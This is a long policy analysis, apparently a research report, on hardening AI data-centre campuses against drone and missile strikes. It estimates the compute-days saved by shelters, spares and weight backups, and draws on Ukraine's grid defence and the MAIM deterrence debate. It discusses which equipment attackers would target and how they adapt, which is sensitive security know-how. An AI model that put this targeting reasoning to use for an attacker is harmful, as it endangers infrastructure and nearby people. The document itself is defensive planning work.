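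In the drone attack, the savings depend mainly on the wait for new high-voltage equipment. If transformers take four years, the selective owner saves 1,475 compute-days instead of 911. If they take only one year, the saving falls only to 875, because the unprotected site still waits for breakers. It drops to about 540 only if both arrive quickly. An owner who has been quoted a short wait for transformers therefore also needs to know the wait for breakers before deciding that shelters are unnecessary.

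When missiles destroy one hall, the saving depends most on how long new fibre cable takes to arrive. A large buyer waits 20 weeks, in which case stored cables and the reserve together save 114 compute-days. A small buyer may wait a year, which raises the saving to about 250. The lead time for core switches hardly changes the saving, because neither of the owners being compared has spares and both wait equally long.

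In the third attack, the compute lost depends almost entirely on how fast the owner can get a building. Each month of construction adds 30 compute-days to the loss without a reserve and 28.5 with one.

The kind of attack changes the results more than any lead time does. The selective owner loses at most 120 compute-days to drones, even with every input at its worst, but at least 573 when all the halls are destroyed. Planners with little time should spend more of it judging the threat than collecting quotations.

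### Strikes on a whole country's computing

If an attack damages only one campus, its owner might get replacement machines from elsewhere in the country. A quantitative model published in 2026 covers attacks on much of the country's computing at once. It forecasts how fast the United States and China, with and without strikes, would reach a given target, such as the computing needed to train a superintelligence or an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

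The model measures computing as effective compute, which is the number of operations the chips can perform multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. If a better method needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles. The author takes the growth of the world's chips from an existing forecast and assumes China has about 14% of them, falling to 9% by the time of the strikes. Software progress also depends on computing, because researchers use chips to test ideas.

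The strikes differ in how much they destroy, whether they also stop chip production, and whether they continue. Destroying 50 to 90% of a country's present computing in one wave makes little difference to the date, because each year adds more computing than the year before. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and would double that every year, but an attack leaves it with 10. If construction continues as planned, the country has 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 310 after two years instead of 400. Without the attack, it would have reached 310 units only about four months earlier.

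Stopping chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but the effect fades once the country has installed most of the chips it needs. Doing both makes the delay last over a longer period of development without raising its peak much. Destroying 90% of new computing every month has by far the largest effect. But in every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years, and the author's overall estimate is one to five years.

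In one variant, the government gives the leading developer nine-tenths of the surviving computing power and of everything built later, and the developer uses it all for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the delay from even the combined strike. After weaker attacks, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

The leading developer could have more computing for research after an attack than before it if the government gave it most of what survived. Suppose the developer starts with a quarter of the country's computing and, as in the model, uses 37% of that to serve customers. Its research then uses about 16% of the national total (0.25 × 0.63). If an attack destroys 80% of the total and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of the rest, research gets 18% of the original total (0.2 × 0.9). The attack would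 have to destroy more than about 82% to leave the developer with less computing for research than before.

The model assumes that the country keeps building on schedule, though its author expects investors and insurers to pull back after an attack, leaving the state to replace their money. It also relies on forecasts of chips and software that may be wrong by years, and it treats all chips as interchangeable. A government that collected chips from many companies would get different generations, in scattered buildings, on networks designed for other work. The transfer would probably take months and yield less than 90% of the chips' nominal capacity.

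### Why surviving weights and code matter more in that case

The model counts only the loss of computing. It assumes that strikes cannot undo past software progress, which is true only if somebody still has the software. As an illustration, a developer whose methods are four times as efficient as published ones would lose three-quarters of its effective compute if it had to fall back on the published methods, the same loss as if an attack had destroyed three-quarters of its chips.

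If a project lost everything, its researchers would remember a good part of the work and could start again from a public model. The damage therefore depends on how far ahead of the public models the project was. A developer level with them would lose a few months, while a leader may lose the advantage that made the government choose it.

Suppose the government gives the owner of the destroyed campus another company's 100,000 accelerators on day 30. With a distant copy, the team resumes on about day 33. Without one, it spends until day 180 rebuilding its code and data, then another 45 days redoing the training. On day 225 it is back where it was before the attack, more than six months later than the team with a copy. The copy saved about 315 days in the example with rented machines, but that team had only a quarter as many chips.

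Under centralisation, developers who have practised restoring their projects on unfamiliar hardware also have an advantage, because code written for one company's chips may run badly on another's. As with rented machines, the other company's staff may be able to access the weights.

### How long the alternatives take to build

Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that an underground data centre would take more than three years to build. He estimates that it would cost over $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new building above ground. A shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. That is only about 3% of the cost of the accelerators in the example, so an AI company could easily afford the shelter.

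The delay is a bigger drawback. If burying the halls delays the opening by one year, the owner loses 365 compute-days for certain. Compared with selective hardening, hardened halls save at most 40 compute-days when drones hit the yard, 254 when missiles hit one hall, and 745 when missiles would have destroyed every hall. Only the last saving exceeds 365 compute-days, so burying the halls makes sense only if the chance of an attack on all of them is above about 49% over the life of the campus (365 ÷ 745). This assumes that the structure always holds and leaves out the extra cost of construction.

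Larry Hall sells bunkers, so he has an interest in quoting a short construction time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect construction to take six to ten years instead of the usual two, and that delay alone would lose the project at least 1,460 compute-days, more than any central estimate in the tables. The actual time for an ordinary cluster may well fall between Hall's estimate and theirs, but nobody seems to have published the construction record of a large underground AI site.

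An owner can avoid the delay by running an ordinary campus while building a second one underground, but only the underground campus will be protected. Using an old bunker may be quicker and cheaper. The least expensive facility that Survival Condo has priced is an existing bunker that costs $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. Its 54,000 square feet would be far more space than a stock of spare parts needs.

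Few companies are building underground. John Bekisz of the consultancy Guidepost told Jones that many operators choose above-ground measures, such as blast-proof windows and vehicle barriers, according to the risk at each location. These help against a car bomb but do little against a missile, which Bekisz said had "not been the top priority".

The United Arab Emirates is one government that has faced this choice. It is revising plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times. Four people familiar with the matter said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes drone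 and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling.

These accounts are anonymous, and officials may still change the plan. Reuters could not establish how close a decision was or how the changes would affect costs and dates. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Construction of the first phase continues, with some modifications to protect it from air attack. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive of a state-owned AI company said that work there had never stopped, and the first 200 megawatts, about as much as the campus in this example, are almost finished.

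If the reports are right, the UAE has chosen to keep building what it has already started, spread out the rest and bury a small part. That resembles selective hardening, except that officials would choose what to bury by how secret it is, not by how long it takes to replace.

Spreading the campus over one country also leaves every site within reach of the same attacker. Iran hit Amazon's buildings in two countries on the same day. In the example, the owner with dispersed sites loses 395 compute-days if one site survives and 790 if neither does. If a campaign that destroys one site has a 30% chance of destroying the other, the expected loss is about 514 compute-days (0.7 × 395 + 0.3 × 790).

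Dispersal also slows large training runs in peacetime. Training one model across distant sites is still difficult, so the largest practical run uses half the chips, and a run that would take 90 days on the whole campus takes about 180 at one site. An owner who mostly serves customers or runs many small experiments is slowed much less. The natural time for an existing campus to disperse is its next expansion, since the new halls would take about two years to build at any site.

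Selective hardening also takes time to prepare. The owner can send copies of the files off site within a week and get cables in about 20 weeks, but a breaker ordered in November 2026 would arrive in spring 2029 at current lead times. Until then, the owner can put walls and gabions around the breakers already installed and space the transformers further apart.

### A rule for choosing

A protection is worth buying if it costs less than the chance of the attack multiplied by the compute-days the protection would save and the value of each compute-day. The table applies this test to the selective owner's purchases, valuing a compute-day at $2.7 million.

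| Purchase (illustrative) | Cost | Attack it helps against | Compute-days saved | Chance of attack needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters, spare breakers and chillers | $50 million | Drones on outdoor equipment | 911 | 2% |
| Spare cables | $15 million | Missiles on one hall and the switch room | 81 | 7% |
| 5% reserve of accelerators | $350 million | Missiles on one hall and the switch room | 33 | Over 100% |

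The table leaves out copies of the files, which save training time rather than capacity. Every owner should make these copies first, whatever attack seems likely, because they cost little and are the only thing an owner can buy that greatly speeds up training after the worst attack.

An owner who mainly expects drones and fragments should shelter the outdoor equipment, including the breakers, and leave the halls unhardened. Compared with these shelters, hardened halls would save only 40 more compute-days, and the reserve would save no additional ones.

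Against one or a few missiles, the owner should add spare cables and, if the work allows it, put the next halls at a distant site. Two sites with shelters and spare cables, but no reserve, would lose about 231 compute-days if missiles hit a hall and switch room at one of them. That is 33 fewer than the selective owner would lose on a single campus, and it saves the $350 million.

If repeated strikes could destroy every hall, adding concrete on the same campus mostly wastes money. The owner should keep copies in at least two distant countries, sign a rental agreement in advance, and secure land and a grid connection outside the attacker's reach. Burying the halls is worth considering only for an owner, probably a government, that thinks such an attack is more likely than not and can wait years for the site to open.

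An owner who cannot tell which attack to expect can make the most worthwhile purchases first: copies, then the outdoor equipment, then cables, then a second site at the next expansion. A reserve of accelerators comes last, unless export controls would prevent the owner from ordering new ones.

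## How attackers adapt and what faster recovery does to deterrence

The recovery estimates assume a single attack by someone who ignores what the owner has protected. A real attacker can see new concrete from above and aim elsewhere. A rival government may also weigh the owner's likely recovery time when deciding whether to attack.

### Russia's changing targets

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid is the longest record of an attacker facing partial protection. In the winter of 2022–23, it fired missiles at high-voltage substations across the country to try to shut down the whole grid. By autumn 2025 it was trying to destroy individual facilities completely, according to Ukrenergo's head, Vitalii Zaichenko, quoted in *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system*. It had also begun striking railway substations and the small substations of regional power companies, mostly near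 the front.

Ukraine had by then moved 69 large autotransformers into concrete shelters, which may have pushed Russia towards other targets. But Russia also had far more drones. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, Ukrenergo's former head, says it launched 400 at energy sites during the whole 2022–23 heating season and was launching 400 in a single night three years later. Vadym Skibitskyi of Ukraine's military intelligence attributes the strikes on small substations mainly to this growth in drone production. With so many cheap drones, small substations would have been worth attacking even if the large ones had no shelters.

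The latest change is more clearly linked to the shelters. Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's board, told a business conference in November 2026 that Russia had moved from precise strikes on main equipment to strikes over wide areas of a substation, often with warheads that scatter small explosives. According to Focus's *Россия переходит к "ковровым" ударам*, he said that the autotransformers are fairly well protected and that crews can repair much of the damage within two or three hours if no second strike follows. The new strikes damage circuit breakers, relays and measuring equipment all over the site, which takes much longer to repair. Katola (2026), in *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs*, adds that replacements for this smaller equipment are slow to arrive.

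Ukrenergo built many of the shelters, so it has an interest in this explanation. The energy ministry's weekly counts are a weak check on it. Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* gives 128 targeted attacks and 219 cases of damage in one November week, then 116 attacks and 161 cases in the next. For the last full week of the month, Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia attacks energy, oil and gas sectors dozens of times* gives 79 attacks and 212 cases. Cases of damage per attack went from 1.7 to 1.4 to 2.7. The last figure fits Yuryk's account, but three weeks are too few to show a trend, and the counts include oil and gas sites.

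### How partial protection fails

When an owner shelters one group of equipment, the next most important group becomes the obvious target. The table shows how much this matters at the 100-megawatt sample site from the transformer section. It assumes that an attack can destroy only one group of outdoor equipment and that the attacker knows what the owner has protected.

| Already protected (illustrative) | Worst remaining loss | Lost compute-days |
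|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Transformers | 961 |
| Transformers | Switchgear and control panels | 345 |
| Transformers, switchgear and panels | Half the chillers | 163 (0.5 × 326) |
| The same, plus spare chillers off site | Half the chillers | 35 (0.5 × 70) |

Once the transformers have shelters, thicker concrete around them would not reduce the remaining 345 compute-days, but protecting the switchgear and panels would cut that number by more than half.

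Some of these shifts leave the defender better off. According to an unnamed energy official in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine's energy grid this winter*, crews can restore damaged power lines within 24 hours, whereas substations need complex repairs. Pylons are hard to shield, but losing one matters less because it is quick to replace. That could change, because strikes have shut down Ukraine's steel industry and the steelmaker Metinvest warns that stocks of material for new pylons will gradually run out.

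An attacker can also attack again during repairs. In late November a strike injured a worker who was repairing an energy facility in Ukraine's Rivne region, Interfax-Ukraine reports. Repeat attacks and air-raid alerts slow repair crews across the country.

A simple model shows why this hurts long repairs much more than short ones. Suppose strikes come at random, every *M* days on average, and each one undoes all the work so far. A repair that needs *R* days without interruption then takes, on average,

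*M* × (e^(*R*/*M*) − 1) days

where e is about 2.718. If strikes come every 30 days on average, the results are:

| Work needed on site | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 12 days |
| 45 days | 104 days |
| 90 days | 573 days |

The 45 days cover installing and testing a transformer, as in the earlier examples. A strike on the site does not restart the wait for a new transformer, because the factory is elsewhere. The model is pessimistic, because few strikes undo all the work done so far, but it suggests a useful way to organise repairs. If crews can split a 90-day job into nine 10-day stages and shelter the work from each stage as they finish it, the job takes about 107 days instead of 573.

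Strikes in a real campaign also come in clusters. President Zelenskyy said in November that Russian forces were concentrating on selected regions for several days at a time, according to Outlook India. An owner with one spare transformer might therefore do better to wait a week or two before installing it, even though the project loses a day of computing for each day of waiting.

An attacker can also hit a shelter until it fails. If each drone hit has a 1% chance of destroying the transformer inside, 20 hits have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of destroying it and 100 hits have a 63% chance. The 1% is invented, but it fits Ukrainian reports of shelters surviving about 20 hits, since most shelters would survive that many at that rate. An owner therefore can't infer much from those reports about whether a shelter would survive 100 hits. An attacker would need far fewer missiles, since a single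 one has already broken through a shelter.

### Planning for an attacker who changes targets

Ukraine began to shelter control equipment and also extended its programme to smaller sites. In October 2025 the government set aside UAH 6 billion (about $136 million) to protect 15 railway substations and more than 100 regional ones. A month later it began drawing up a wider second list, and by then companies and officials had proposed over 350 sites.

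By then Russia was already striking such places. Oleksandr Kharchenko of the Energy Research Centre blames the delay partly on complacency after a winter with almost no power cuts. Money was another obstacle, because regional companies depend on a regulated tariff that includes nothing for shelters. Kharchenko says a director who built one anyway would go to prison. An AI developer has more freedom, but its board or lenders may still take months to approve unbudgeted work. It makes sense to have the designs and budget for the next step approved before builders finish the current one.

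Protecting a site in balanced steps means spending next on whatever would now cause the largest loss, as in the table for the sample site. For equipment that shelters cannot cover, fast repair is the main protection. Dmytro Sakharuk, an executive at the Ukrainian power company DTEK, thinks that only air defence may be able to protect large thermal power plants from missiles. DTEK has concentrated on restoring its plants quickly, and spent almost UAH 10 billion (about $227 million) on repairs between 2022 and 2024. An AI site's cooling yard is also hard to shelter, so it too depends mainly on fast repair.

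Repairs also use up spare parts. According to energy minister Denys Shmyhal's figures, cited in h.ua's *Понад 350 ударів по енергетиці* (2026), Russia damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment in September and October, and about 350 of them were lost. If more than half of the damaged equipment is repairable, an owner needs small parts such as insulators and control boards as well as complete spares. Keeping these in at least two stores, away from the site and from each other, reduces the chance that one strike destroys them all.

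The earlier advice to sign a standing contract with installers also has a weakness. Contractors who can build on time are scarce, and Ukrenergo sometimes loses them to customers who pay more, Yuryk says in Fakty's *Не вистачає високовольтного обладнання та підрядників* (2026). Ukrenergo's own repair crews are one of its main strengths because they can start as soon as the emergency service lets them in. An AI developer could train its own small crew to do the first few weeks of electrical work.

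After each attack, including attacks on other companies' sites, the planner should check:

- which parts the attack damaged, and whether the plan had expected that
- how long each repair step really took
- what the repairs took out of storage, and whether the owner has reordered it
- which chain of repairs is now the longest.

A site needs to reorder spares before it finishes repairs. If a transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, a site that uses its only spare has no backup for about two and a half years.

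The owner should also consider who else would be hurt if attackers changed targets. If they can't destroy a campus's transformers, they may attack the utility's lines and substations, which also serve homes and hospitals. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise building data centres in remote places to keep cities out of the crossfire. A separate grid connection would also help protect the public.

### What the authors of MAIM say about hardening

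All this planning assumes that somebody will attack, but the argument for MAIM is partly about preventing attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state with vastly better AI could threaten its rivals' survival, and that losing control of such AI would threaten everyone's. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project that came close to building such AI, and large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so each has a reason to hold back.

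The argument for deterrence depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare hardened data centres with defences against nuclear missiles, which could have tempted a protected state to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited those defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying large data centres, and warn that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. They also doubt that burying a project would work, because rivals could sabotage it during the long construction or threaten something else the state values.

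Their warning concerns whole data centres, and they don't discuss protecting only a few parts. The treaty they cite restricted missile defences but allowed each side two defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. An understanding about AI could likewise allow shelters for transformers and data while ruling out buried compute halls.

Whether partial protection would undermine MAIM depends on the kind of attack. In the four-hall example, selective hardening prevented nearly all of the loss from drones but very little of the loss from missile strikes on every hall. It therefore takes away the rival's cheapest way to cause a long delay, but missiles, the most violent way, remain almost as effective.

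### Would faster recovery invite an attack?

Someone who accepts MAIM could object that faster recovery weakens deterrence. An owner who expects to recover within weeks has less reason to hold back, and a rival who wants a long delay has to destroy much more. The opposite argument is that the rival may not strike at all, because gaining only a few weeks from a limited strike is hardly worth the risk of retaliation.

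A rough calculation shows when each argument holds. The table counts 30 lost compute-days as one month of delay. It gives the downside of attacking, including any retaliation, as the number of months of delay that would make the attack worthwhile. The downside figures are invented, and the delays come from the four-hall example.

| Attack (illustrative) | Cost to the rival | Net gain, nothing protected | Net gain, selective hardening |
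|---|---|---|---|
| Drones on outdoor equipment | 6 months | 26.0 (32.0 − 6) | −4.3 (1.7 − 6) |
| Missiles on one hall, switches and storage | 10 months | 2.6 (12.6 − 10) | −1.2 (8.8 − 10) |
| Missiles on all four halls | 20 months | 6.3 (26.3 − 20) | 5.2 (25.2 − 20) |

Without protection, the rival does best by sending drones. With selective hardening, only an attack on all four halls is still worthwhile, so the protection turns a limited strike into a much larger one. But if the rival would need more than about 25 months of delay to justify the largest attack, no attack is worthwhile and the protection prevents a strike. The result depends on how much more a rival fears the response to a large attack than to a small one.

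In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that an attacker would have considerable reason to fear retaliation. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous for the attacker. Between nuclear powers at peace, then, selective hardening is more likely to discourage an attack than to make it larger. The opposite is more likely in a war, where one more strike adds little to the attacker's risks. The attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia all happened during wars.

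Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that threats of sabotage would restrain anyone. They argue that AI progress has no event as clear as a missile launch to trigger a response. Governments may not recognise a decisive advance, or may not risk war over it, and an owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere. If they are right, MAIM provides little deterrence for quick recovery to weaken. They describe a different strategy, in which the United States would harden AI projects, threaten massive retaliation and hide their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without agreed limits.

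A defender of MAIM, replying below their article, proposed thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as a clear line. They expected this stage to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. If so, a strike that stops the work for 50 days would interrupt that stage, while one that stops it for 961 days would probably let the rival catch up. This difference is the strongest reason to think selective hardening could weaken MAIM, at least if one campus does most of the work.

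A whole country's progress depends much less on one campus. In the strike model from the previous section, attacks delayed a country by a few years but did not stop it. The longer delays came from attacks on chip production and new computing capacity, which sheltering a transformer does not prevent. Growth in chip supply has probably reduced the threat of sabotage more than shelters do.

Copies of the weights and code may be the exception, because they preserve the software progress that the model assumes. Satellites can't see them, either. If sabotage deters mainly by threatening to set back a project's methods, then these copies, which are the first protection every owner should buy, also weaken the threat most. That isn't a good reason to keep the only copy beside the compute hall, where an ordinary fire could destroy years of work. It would be strange for a government to accept that risk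 to make its rivals feel safer.

### Strikes before the shelters are ready

A rival might also attack early, while the owner is still building. The nearest precedent is again Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russia may have begun its latest winter campaign earlier than usual to hit the grid before Ukraine improves its defences against new ballistic missiles and jet drones, according to Glavcom's *Росія змінила тактику ударів по Україні перед зимою*. The institute also mentions Ukrainian successes at the front, which may have led Russia to rely more on long-range strikes. Russia only had to bring forward a campaign it has run every winter since 2022, which is a much smaller decision than starting a war to attack before construction is finished.

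Even without shelters, a government has an incentive to strike early, because attacks on chip production become less effective over time in the strike model. But early on, it also has the least evidence that a rival's AI is dangerous enough to justify an attack.

The owner can shorten the period in which a rival is tempted to attack early by buying and storing the spares first and building the visible shelters last. Once the spares are stored, a rival gains less by attacking early, whether or not the shelters are finished.

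This works only if the rival knows about the spares. A government that doesn't will expect a strike to stop the campus for 961 days. An owner who wants to remove the temptation to strike should therefore publish the number of spares and the results of its restore drills, but not the addresses of the stores. The drawback is that rivals will also learn that limited sabotage will no longer hold the project back. An owner who doesn't intend to race for dominance needs rivals to believe that at least as much as it needs the shelters.

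### A weight vault or a secret compute hall

Rivals may not believe that a project is protecting only its critical parts. A new underground room with thick walls and armed guards could be a vault for model weights or the start of a hidden training site, and the two may look alike from above during the digging.

Once running, a storage site uses far less power than a training site. Five petabytes of files fit on 250 drives of 20 terabytes each. At 10 watts per drive, they use 2.5 kilowatts, and servers and cooling might raise the total to 10 (illustrative figures). A single rack of 72 current accelerators needs 140 kilowatts, and a hall with 25,000 accelerators needs about 49 megawatts. A hardened building with a 10-kilowatt supply therefore cannot train a large model.

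Other protected parts are harder to distinguish:

- A sheltered core-switch room draws about 2 megawatts, enough for 14 racks, or about 1,000 accelerators. That is too few for a serious bid for dominance, but enough to make a rival suspicious.
- A stored reserve of 5,040 accelerators uses no power, so a rival that tracks chip deliveries may know that they exist without knowing whether somebody is running them.
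- A buried compute hall would need a large power line and a way to release its heat, but the owner could explain both as preparations for an ordinary campus next door.

Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but Wildeford and Delaney think underground construction, or better methods of training across scattered machines, might allow a project to develop in relative secrecy. Satellite detection probably works against today's largest clusters, which need hundreds of megawatts, but less well against a 10-megawatt site.

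Owners can remove much of the doubt. The simplest way is to keep an encrypted copy of the weights in an ordinary building in another country instead of digging a vault. The site would look like any other rented room. If an owner wants a vault, an outside inspector could check the size of its power supply without going in, so the inspection need not give anyone a chance to steal the weights.

Stored accelerators need a different check. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report roughly where they are, but a chip that is switched off can't report anything. Their other proposal, tamper-evident cameras that confirm declared chips are still in place, would suit a warehouse better, as would seals on the racks.

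An inspector who reports to a rival also tells it where the defender keeps its spares. A trusted third country could instead confirm the number of spares and keep their location secret. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine AI systems that would inspect a site and report only whether it complied, though they call the idea speculative. Until such arrangements exist, a second site that openly runs ordinary work would alarm a rival less than a sealed warehouse, and it also did better in the earlier cost comparison.
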